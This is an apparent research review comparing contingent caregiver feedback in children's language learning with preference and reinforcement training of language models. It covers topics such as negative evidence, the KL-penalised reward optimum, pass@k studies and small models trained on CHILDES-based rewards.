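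A baby may vocalise more when shapes appear because the shapes reinforce vocalising, or because the baby has a sense of causing them and enjoys it or wants to explore it. Diprossimo and colleagues point out that a simple artificial agent with no model of cause and effect could produce the same rise, so they looked at what babies did when the monkey stopped responding. A baby who tries harder at that point might be testing whether it still has control, but the babies in their study did not clearly do this.

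Goldstein's seven- and eight-month-olds showed an extinction burst when the toy car stopped responding. In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) built a computer model that produces such a burst by searching for the cause of an effect and testing its hypothesis when a prediction fails. But rats and pigeons also show extinction bursts after ordinary conditioning, so the burst alone can't show whether the infants were testing a cause or had only been conditioned.

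Goldstein told The Sector that babies may start with "a contingency detector", which is much simpler than knowledge of how people act, but doubted that the car experiment would work with two-year-olds. The tablet, monkey and car experiments measured vocalising and attention, so they don't show that a baby could learn a word from any of these objects.

One experiment suggests that interaction may affect how a child uses a word more than whether the child learns it. Bannard and Tomasello (2012), in *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, taught words to 24-month-olds either through interaction or in a nonsocial setting. The children pointed to the right object for the experimenter only when they had learned the word through interaction, but they looked at the right object for words from both settings.

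Bannard and Tomasello propose that the two tests reflect two kinds of learning. Alternatively, the children may have formed the same link between word and object in both settings, and learned from interaction to use it when answering a person. A researcher who relied on pointing alone would have concluded that the children in the nonsocial setting had learned nothing.

### Do children need to be told when they are wrong?

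A response can also show a child that something was a mistake. Linguists call information about what is not allowed in a language "negative evidence", and have long disagreed about whether children get it and whether they need it. A child who says both "goed" and "went" will hear "went" many times, but no correct sentence states that "goed" is wrong. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that if a class of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner who sees only correct sentences can be guaranteed to settle on the right language. For many such classes, a learner who is also told which sentences are incorrect can be guaranteed to do so.

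Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied transcripts of three American children and reported in 1970 that the parents' approval depended on whether a sentence was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. When a girl called Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, the mother agreed. When another child said in a grammatical sentence that a Walt Disney programme aired on Tuesday, the parent objected because the day was wrong. Brown and Hanlon noted the irony that children raised this way become adults who speak very grammatically but are not especially truthful.

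Parents may still give subtler signals. In 1984 Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and two colleagues found that mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 20 per cent of their children's ungrammatical sentences and 12 per cent of the grammatical ones. Each reply therefore carries a little information about whether a sentence is grammatical. If a child says the same doubtful sentence many times and keeps track of the replies, each repetition by the mother raises the odds that the sentence is wrong by a factor of 20/12, or about 1.67. Each time she doesn't repeat it, those odds fall by a factor of 88/80, or 1.1. If the sentence is wrong, the odds grow by a typical factor of only about 1.026 per attempt, so the child would need well over a hundred attempts to get from even odds to nineteen to one.

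Gary Marcus calculated in 1993 that a child would have to repeat a sentence verbatim more than 85 times to rule it out, which children don't do. Marcus also argued that parents differ in which signals they give, that they give fewer as children get older, and that no signal covers every type of error.

Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark replied in 2003 that parents often check what a child meant by saying it correctly, which is more useful than just reacting to the error. A child who says "he falled", for example, may hear "He fell? Is he all right?" The child now has two forms for the same meaning, one of them from an adult, and can see exactly where they differ. Marcus's arithmetic doesn't apply here, because a single reply both signals the error and supplies the correct form.

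Chouinard and Clark studied five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated the children's mistakes more often than they repeated the children's correct sentences, and at similar rates for mistakes in pronunciation, word choice and grammar. The children sometimes repeated the corrected part or objected that the adult had misunderstood them, so they were clearly listening. This is good reason to think the children received negative evidence, but weaker reason to think they needed it, because a child can repeat a correction without remembering it. Sturdy and Nicoladis note that in some cultures parents do not address children directly until the children begin to speak, and that all typically developing children still learn to speak.

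A learner can learn without correction by noticing what never turns up. Gold's proof requires the learner to succeed on any sequence of correct sentences, however odd. But a learner who can assume that people speak in typical ways may conclude, after hearing "went" a thousand times and never "goed", that adults don't say "goed".

### A learner without a gaze to follow

Next-token training builds this kind of inference into every step. A language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so making "went" more likely must make some of the alternatives less likely. A base model therefore gets a great deal of indirect negative evidence from text that contains no corrections. But it gets no information about the mistakes it would make when writing a whole answer by itself. That information would be closer to what a reformulation gives a child.

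Much of the rest of what a responsive adult does may have no equivalent in language model training. A toddler has a few seconds to work out which object the speaker means, and learns little from whatever it fails to notice. In a language model's first stage of training, the training program calculates an adjustment for every token, so none is missed through inattention. If contingency helps children mainly by directing their limited attention, there is little reason to expect the same benefit for a model trained on text. Better timing also couldn't show such a model which object a word stands for, since the text contains no objects.

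## Does preference training do more than reweight imitation?

In the ideal result of preference training, each answer's probability equals its probability under the starting model multiplied by a number that depends on its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. This resembles the reweighting hypothesis, but it describes only which answers a network gives, and a network can come to give the same answers for very different reasons.

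### The objective and its solution

Suppose that a text $y$ follows a prompt $x$ and consists of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$. A model $\pi$ gives each token a probability, and imitation adjusts the weights to reduce the next-token loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Over a large body of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If seven in ten writers repeat a misconception, a perfect imitator will repeat it seven times in ten.

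For preference training, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The usual reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$ and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point more than its rival wins about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert points out that adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities. A score therefore only ranks an answer against other answers to the same prompt, and no particular score means "true".

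The language model then trains to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over those answers. It grows as the model moves away from the starting model $\pi_0$, which has usually had some supervised fine-tuning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse" and point out that even a perfect reward would not prevent it.

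To find the best model, divide the whole quantity by $\beta$. This leaves the average of $r/\beta - \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. In terms of $\pi^*$, the divided quantity equals $\log Z(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, and a divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$.

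Suppose a question has a common false answer, a true answer and "I don't know", with starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Let $\beta$ be 0.5, and suppose the raters know the truth and give the three answers rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. The factors $e^{r/\beta}$ are then 1, about 7.4 and about 2.7. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these factors gives about 0.70, 1.85 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum gives final probabilities of about 0.26, 0.69 and 0.05. If the raters share the misconception, the rewards of the first two answers swap, and the false answer's probability rises to about 0.93.

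| Answer | Start | Reward if raters know the truth | End | Reward if raters share the misconception | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common false answer | 0.70 | 0 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.93 |
| True answer | 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The same procedure makes the model much more truthful or much less so, depending only on the raters. "I don't know" does not become more likely even when raters reward it more than the false answer. An answer becomes more likely only if its factor is larger than the average factor, $Z(x)$, and the factor for "I don't know", 2.7, is almost exactly average. Raters who want a model to admit ignorance more often must therefore reward "I don't know" enough to raise its factor above $Z(x)$.

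Direct preference optimisation reaches the same ideal solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward as $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z(x)$. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, so the difference between the rewards depends only on how far the model has raised or lowered each answer's probability relative to $\pi_0$. Training can then adjust the language model directly to make the raters' choices probable. In practice the two methods can differ, because this loss depends only on the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert describes how the probabilities of both answers often fall, with that of the rejected answer falling faster. The lost probability may go to answers that no rater has seen.

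### Why almost any change counts as reweighting

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and the trained model approximates the posterior. On this reading, the starting model can already produce every answer, and the reward only changes how probable each one is. They add that one can approximate the same posterior without further training, by generating answers from the starting model and discarding some. In the example, keeping every true answer, 37 per cent of the "I don't know"s and 14 per cent of the false answers would give the same mixture as the trained model.

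Two results from 2023 seemed to support this. The first was LIMA, the experiment with 1,000 selected examples that the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from. In the second, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues gave base models a short instruction and three sample answers in the prompt, without changing the models' weights. They reported that the models then did about as well as versions that had been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Both results concern general chat, where a good answer depends mostly on tone and layout, and Lambert points out that Meta would not train its own chat models on the LIMA dataset alone.

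The formula itself gives less support than these experiments do. If a trained model gives some probability to the same outputs as the starting model, putting the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ into the formula returns exactly that trained model. This holds whether the model learned chemistry from a textbook or had its weights scrambled. Language models normally give every string of tokens some probability, so the condition rules out almost nothing. "Preference training only reweights the starting model" is therefore true in the same sense that all learning only reweights what a learner might have said.

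The claim is informative only if it limits the size of the factors. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a reward advantage of one point multiplies the odds of an answer by about seven, which we would naturally call a change of emphasis. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the same advantage multiplies them by about 485 million, so an answer that nobody would ever have seen from the starting model could become the trained model's usual reply.

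The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. Raters judge answers to a limited number of prompts, and the model's behaviour on every other prompt depends on how those weights generalise. Two networks trained on questions about popular misconceptions might both give the true answer 69 per cent of the time, one by using an internal state that tracks truth and the other by preferring whichever answer is less common in its training text. Their outputs on the training questions fit the same formula, but the second network will get a question wrong when the common answer is right. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which is that the network may be unable to produce the ideal distribution with any setting of its weights.

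### Whose answers does the model learn from?

A clean test of contingency would change only whose answers are judged. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) came close in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In their experiments with language models, a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons scored the language model's answers. The researchers varied how many answers the language model generated before training on them. With small batches, it always learned from fresh answers, while with large ones it often learned from answers an earlier version of itself had written.

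Fresh answers helped more when the starting model rarely gave the best answers. In one task, the shortest answers earned the highest reward. The starting model rarely gave these, and fresh answers led to faster learning and better results. In another task, the highest reward went to answers of about average length, which the starting model gave often, and freshness made hardly any difference. In a more realistic test, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model standing in for human preferences, fresher answers again led to higher rewards.

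The model trained on fresh answers had no extra information about what raters like, because every version used scores derived from the same comparisons. It did better because the scores applied to answers it was currently likely to write. This is some evidence that contingency helps, but stale answers are still the model's own, so the experiment is more like delaying the mother's smile than giving it to another baby. By the same logic, contingency should matter little in the worked example, where the true answer starts with a probability of 0.25 and raters would see it often. It would matter more if that probability started at 0.0001.

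A 2025 comparison by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, which Lambert describes, found a much larger effect. A model followed written directions through city streets, choosing each move. It trained with compass directions, such as "north", and was then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts raised its test accuracy per step from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent.

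Lambert's conclusion that the fine-tuning destroyed spatial reasoning the model had before may be too strong. A model that guessed between left and right would score far more than 1.3 per cent, so the low score suggests that the model kept answering in the trained format, which it could have done with its spatial reasoning intact. The comparison also changes two things at once: whose outputs the model learns from, and whether it gets a reward or a demonstration.

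Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated these factors better. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and measured how much its other abilities declined. Reinforcement learning improved the model on the new task and left its scores on older tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning could match that improvement only if those scores fell.

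They then compared four training methods on the science questions. Two used the model's own answers, one penalising wrong answers and the other training only on the right ones. The other two used outside answers, one with examples of what to avoid and one without. The two methods that used the model's own answers preserved old abilities better, and penalising wrong answers made little difference. Tajwar and colleagues did find a benefit from making bad answers less likely, but they measured how well a model learned a new preference, not what it forgot.

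Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference in forgetting by how far training moves a model from where it started. Many different models can succeed at a task, and one that learns from its own successful answers tends to settle on a solution close to its starting point. They prove a version of this for right-or-wrong rewards under simplifying conditions. They also tested a small network on a toy task where any even digit was a correct label for a picture of an even digit. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In language models the figure was 71 per cent. Changes in the toy network's internal activations predicted forgetting much less well, at 52 per cent, so the change in a network's outputs is a poor measure of how much has changed inside it.

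If distance is the explanation, a learner should not need feedback on its own behaviour, only examples close to what it already does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the toy case by working out the set of correct labels closest to the network's starting behaviour and training on those by plain imitation. The network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. They also trained one model by reinforcement and another to imitate its outputs, and the imitator learned and retained as much as the first model.

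The imitator is the best machine counterpart to a yoked baby in this literature, and unlike the babies, it did just as well as the learner it copied. The model it copied had presumably started from the same weights, which gave it the advantage of learning from a model much like itself. Still, the result is good evidence that on-policy training helps language models by supplying suitable examples, and that the response doesn't need to be linked to the model's own act.

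Common practice supports the same conclusion. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models released in 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, built their preference data entirely from other models' answers. In each pair, the preferred answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. Preference training on such data works well, although Lambert's summary of controlled comparisons says that methods that generate fresh answers do slightly better.

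Random rewards are even closer to the smiles that the yoked babies got. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites work in which random rewards, and training that only made the model more certain, improved a model's reasoning under suitable conditions. In those cases, the content of the feedback can't have produced the gain. The model must already have had some tendency to give better answers, and the updates made it do so more consistently.

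### Selecting abilities or adding them

The sharpest form of the reweighting hypothesis concerns reasoning, where an automatic check can supply the reward. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts will usually fail at pass@1, but has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

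The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. Programs are also hard to get right by luck, because they have to pass a series of tests.

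Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. The base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. A better contrast came from a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, which solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. So imitation added new abilities, whereas feedback selected among those the model already had, as the silent mothers' smiles did with infants.

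The trained models could no longer solve some problems that their base models could, so real training did worse than ideal reweighting. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the formula for ideal reweighting makes right answers more likely on every problem where the base model had any chance. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, a success rate of 2 per cent would rise to about 13 per cent, and pass@k would rise at every k.

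Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify a likely cause. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the weight update. With groups of eight, this happens about 85 per cent of the time for a problem that the model solves on 2 per cent of attempts. Meanwhile, the easier problems keep changing the weights, which can make the model lose its rare solutions to the hard ones.

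Cai and colleagues then looked for problems near the edge of what each model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they selected about twenty, gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to them, and continued with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 an average of 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. A few demonstrations were enough for the models to find new solutions, which feedback then made reliable.

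Other researchers have questioned the measurements. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* cites a study that counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that reinforcement learning did extend what the base model could do. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems and found that the result depended on how long an answer could be. The base model never overtook the trained one at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but clearly did at 32,000. Shorter limits had cut off many of the base model's answers, which then counted as failures. This supports Yue and colleagues' finding when answers have room to finish, but makes comparisons with tight limits hard to trust. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same outcome as Yue and colleagues in a small test on a 14-billion-parameter model, where the trained model was about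 two points ahead with one attempt but behind the base model with 64.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested where the gain from training comes from. A 4-billion-parameter base model wrote solutions to problems from the AIME, a hard American school contest. Wherever its most likely next token differed from that of its trained counterpart, the researchers used the trained model's token. They replaced only about 4 per cent of tokens, yet this recovered 90 per cent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 per cent alone.

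People who call training superficial often have these numbers in mind, and the description does fit the opening word. But the later replacements contributed more, and Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce their effect with simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" to prompt a second look. Each replacement also affects everything the base model writes after it, and with the replacements its solutions became nearly twice as long.

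The same study tested the idea that training merely sharpens the base model, making its likely answers even more likely. Sampling from a mathematically sharpened base model helped a little on easier problems and gave no consistent gain on the AIME. This counts against sharpening but not against reweighting in general, because a reward can also favour an answer that was unlikely under the base model, as it does for the true answer in the worked example.

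Some experiments do appear to show new abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned a set of simple operations separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one operation to the result of another, which it had not seen done, and it could use this skill in new settings. Qu's own tests with three small models show that this learning can easily fail. Some models could perform every operation reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. Reinforcement learning worked well after the models were given a modest number of examples of combined operations.

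Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds reasoning that was absent from the base model by improving the individual steps. Suppose a solution takes thirty steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. It will complete the solution about once in four and a half million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed about once in five. This change can be accurately described either as a moderate reweighting of steps the model could already do or as a new ability to complete whole solutions.

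The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on a model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on models partway through pretraining raised their scores with both one attempt and 32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised only the one-attempt score. This difference can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' result, because their mathematics models had also skipped supervised fine-tuning. The base models in the 2026 study might also have caught up with the reinforcement-trained ones if given more than 32 attempts.

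Reinforcement learning may also affect tasks with several rounds of action differently from single answers. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that look up information as they work. In one category of task, the trained model scored 34 per cent with one attempt, against 36 for its base model, but was four points ahead with 64 attempts. The training objective can also matter. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a new objective solved every 2025 AIME problem that its base model or a GRPO-trained version could solve, and three that neither could. The base model had assigned the successful solutions very low probability. Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing comes from small models and standard methods, and these results make it unsafe to generalise from it.

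Qu argues that the answer depends on what the starting model can do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, feedback makes them more frequent. If it has only the parts of a solution, feedback can help it combine them, as long as it occasionally produces a working combination by chance. If it lacks the parts, it needs other training first.

Qu's scheme is about reasoning, but it can be extended to truthfulness. A popular misconception usually belongs to the first case, because a model trained on a great deal of text has seen both the myth and its correction and will sometimes give the correction unprompted. Feedback can then make the model give the correction much more consistently without teaching it anything about the subject. A fact that appears nowhere in the training text belongs to the last case. A rater can then only choose between wrong answers and admissions of ignorance,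 so the model can't learn the fact from the rater's choices, however many there are.

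## What happens when small language models get child-like feedback?

Researchers can't respond to one group of children only with smiles and to another only with requests to repeat themselves, then compare their grammar, but they can run a similar experiment with small language models. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained copies of the same small network on different kinds of caregiver response and measured how each kind affected the network's grammar, in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*

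### From a caregiver's reply to a reward

The training text comes from CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers. Liu and colleagues first trained a two-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next word in the caregivers' speech, leaving out what the children said. They trained models on 100,000, 1 million and 10 million words and used these input-only models as baselines.

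They then built a reward model for each kind of response, training it to predict one feature of a caregiver's next reply from what a real child had just said. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". A reward model trained on many such exchanges should give low scores to sentences with a missing subject. Liu and colleagues then used the reward model's scores to fine-tune the small language model on its own utterances by reinforcement learning.

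This feedback is contingent, but it is much less informative than the feedback a child gets. The model receives only a number instead of a reply, and the reward model scores each utterance without using the surrounding conversation.

### Which responses helped

The experiment compared four kinds of caregiver response. In structural alignment, the caregiver reuses the child's grammatical pattern, as when "I eat" gets the reply "Mommy eats too". To measure this, the researchers labelled each word's part of speech and counted how many pairs of neighbouring labels the two utterances shared. Semantic contingency is how close the reply is in meaning to what the child said. Affective feedback is warmth or approval, which the researchers estimated with a program that classifies emotions in text. Communicative feedback includes acknowledgements such as "okay", which suggest that the caregiver understood,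 and clarification requests such as "what?", which suggest that the caregiver did not.

After training, the models produced up to 10,000 utterances per run. A separate classifier, trained on people's judgements of real children's speech, labelled each utterance as grammatical or not. The table shows how the probability of a grammatical utterance changed relative to the input-only model.

| Reward | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
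|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Clarification requests | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgements | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

A change of +0.077 means about eight more grammatical utterances in every hundred. The figures account for differences in utterance length and in how often the models produced non-words. All the changes were statistically significant except those for acknowledgements. A general-purpose grammar corrector gave broadly similar results. With only 100,000 words of pretraining, the results varied too much between runs to be informative.

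Every model went through the same reinforcement learning procedure, so the opposite signs must come from differences in what was rewarded. But the experiment had no yoked model, which would have received the scores for another model's utterances. It therefore compares kinds of feedback but doesn't test whether feedback has to depend on the learner's own behaviour.

Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of structural alignment to caregivers being competent speakers, who are more likely to reuse a child's pattern when it is well formed. Caregivers can do this without intending to teach. The reward may also have favoured patterns that are common in adult speech, because those are the most likely to appear in any reply. The trained model's sample utterances ("he is a turtle", "you are a good boy", "i am a monkey") fit this explanation. If it is right, structural alignment partly repeated the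 first stage of training, which also taught the model to sound like a caregiver.

### How relevant replies could make grammar worse

The harm from semantic contingency is surprising, because a caregiver who stays on the child's topic has presumably understood the child. The researchers had expected well-formed utterances to get more relevant replies. But caregivers also stay very close to a child's meaning when they correct how the child said it, as in the reformulations that Chouinard and Clark studied.

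Suppose a child says "he a lion" and her father answers "Yes, he's a lion". The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, so the exchange gets a high score for semantic contingency, and the reward model learns to score "he a lion" highly. The language model trained on this reward produced "he a lion".

The child in that conversation hears the missing verb, but the language model gets only the father's approval, without his correction. Liu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, which could be tested by removing reformulations from the data and retraining the reward model. If it is right, the harm came from reducing a reply that demonstrated correct grammar to a single score, and the result is not evidence that relevant replies harm children's grammar.

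Although rewarding semantic contingency hurt grammar, it led the model to use more content words than the baseline and a more varied vocabulary than the other kinds of feedback did. Affective feedback, which also hurt grammar, made the model's utterances longer, giving it more chances to make mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that a similar effect in babies could encourage longer vocalisations and so help them learn to produce speech sounds.

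### Better speech, same test scores

Researchers also test grammar with minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ in one small way, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Two standard collections are BLiMP and Zorro, a version of BLiMP with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children. None of the rewards based on caregivers' responses, not even structural alignment, reliably improved scores on either collection.

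Liu and colleagues trained an idealised reward model on labelled sentences from the tests themselves, BLiMP and Zorro. This reward improved both the test scores and the generated speech. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise these scores in a very small model, at least when the reward contains the kind of information needed for the tests. The rewards based on caregivers' responses apparently contained too little of it.

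Mitja Nikolaus and Fourtassi introduced this design in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, which they went on to publish in a journal in 2026. They used only clarification requests as the reward. Their models also produced more grammatical utterances but did no better on difficult grammar tests.

Rewards that have little to do with grammar have given similar results. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of dialogue between children and caregivers. They then used direct preference optimisation to make it favour a child's real reply to a caregiver over a random child utterance. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from 64.3 to 68.4 per cent, while its accuracy on Zorro, a grammar benchmark, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 per cent.

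Reinforcement learning on the model's own replies lowered its accuracy at picking the real reply to between 60.6 and 63.7 per cent, under all four scoring methods tried. Stored pairs did help, so the results go against the expectation that contingent feedback works better. But they aren't a fair test of contingency, because the stored pairs had the same form as the accuracy test, while the scores measured other things, such as word overlap with a larger model's reply. The reinforcement learning was also unstable at times.

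In another 2025 experiment, described by Padovani and colleagues, Lennart Stöpler and colleagues rewarded successful communication more directly. One model summarised a passage, and a second model had to answer a question using only the summary. The first model was rewarded when the answer was right. This training changed how the first model wrote but did not improve its scores on linguistic tests.

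Padovani's model was an entry in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. In the interaction track, a small student model can also learn from a larger teacher. The organisers' interactive baseline was rewarded for continuing stories as the teacher did. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) reports that this baseline did slightly worse on BLiMP and several other tests than a model trained only to predict the next word.

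Mayer Martins and colleagues used the track's set-up for storytelling. Their student continued an opening that included "Once upon a time", and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rated the stories for readability, coherence and creativity. After training on these ratings, a student pretrained on 90 million words scored higher than one pretrained on 500 million words without feedback. The team describes the feedback stage, in which the student took in only 1 million words, as matching 410 million words of ordinary training.

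This comparison makes the method look more efficient than it is. The student also wrote 20 million words, and the teacher had learned from far more text than any student in the experiment. The same teacher supplied the reward and the final ratings, so some of the gain may come from learning to write what that teacher rates highly. Feedback training also took 20 hours of GPU time per model, while pretraining on 900 million words took less than ten.

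The most heavily pretrained student's scores on most BabyLM tests barely changed. The main exception was entity tracking, which tests whether a model can identify what state something is in after a series of events, where accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. Writing a coherent story requires keeping track of its characters and objects, so the reward may have improved a skill that the teacher never tested directly. This is the best hint from the text-only studies that feedback can change more than style. But scores on the same test in Padovani's experiments ranged from 16 to 36 per cent depending on the reward, so a gain of under three points could easily be noise.

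### Why might production and test scores come apart?

A model can make fewer mistakes by producing fewer difficult sentences. Suppose 20 per cent of its utterances use a difficult construction, and 70 per cent of those are grammatical. The other 80 per cent are simple sentences, such as "that is a chair", and 95 per cent of those are grammatical. Overall, 90 per cent of its utterances are grammatical. If feedback cuts the difficult construction to 5 per cent of utterances, the overall share rises to nearly 94 per cent, although the model is no better at either kind of sentence.

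That would be the simplest form of reweighting, and the gain is about as large as that from clarification requests. Liu and colleagues' correction for length would remove only part of this effect, because a hard sentence can be as short as an easy one. Comparing error rates within each construction before and after feedback would show whether the model had improved or was only using easier constructions more often.

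Another possibility is that the tests miss what the model learned. Fourtassi reports that at least 40 per cent of children's grammatical errors involve leaving out a required element, like the "I" in "Need some milk". BLiMP and Zorro don't target this kind of error, so a model could learn to include subjects without scoring any higher. Liu and colleagues therefore think it is too early to conclude that caregiver feedback adds no grammatical knowledge, and want tests built around the mistakes that children and models make.

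Psychologists have the same difficulty with children. In Bannard and Tomasello's experiment, pointing and looking gave different pictures of what the two-year-olds had learned.

Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, looked for changes inside the network as well as in its output. They trained a model with fewer than 3 million parameters on about 725,000 words that parents had said to babies in their first year. The model then held conversations with Google's Gemini, which played the parent and scored the intelligibility of each of the model's utterances from 0 to 100. Over 4,000 rounds of training with this score as the reward, intelligibility rose by roughly 12 points, and the model's utterances became more like those of real children.

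The feedback changed what the model said, but words from the same category had activations about as similar after training as before. For grammatical categories, such as nouns and verbs, the correlation was 0.35 both times. For categories of meaning, such as animals and food, it went from 0.26 to 0.22, which was not a significant change.

This is more direct evidence than a grammar test can give, and it supports the view that feedback does not change a model's representations. But the learning rate was very low, so the training may have been too weak to reorganise them. Similarity between single words is also a coarse measure and could miss a change in how the model combines words.

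### Practice with a teacher

*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) found that feedback sped up word learning. The experiment used feedback from the start of training instead of adding it to a finished base model. The student began as an untrained GPT-2 and alternated three steps of next-token prediction with one interactive step. In the interactive step, the student and a fully trained teacher each continued the same five-token opening, and the student learned from both continuations.

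The rewards depended on the student's "age", the number of training steps it had taken. A separate network estimated how many steps a model would usually need to produce a given text. If the estimate was $\hat{n}$ and the student had taken $n$ steps, the reward was $\log(\hat{n}/n)$. Text advanced for the student's age earned a positive reward, and the same text would earn a negative one much later in training.

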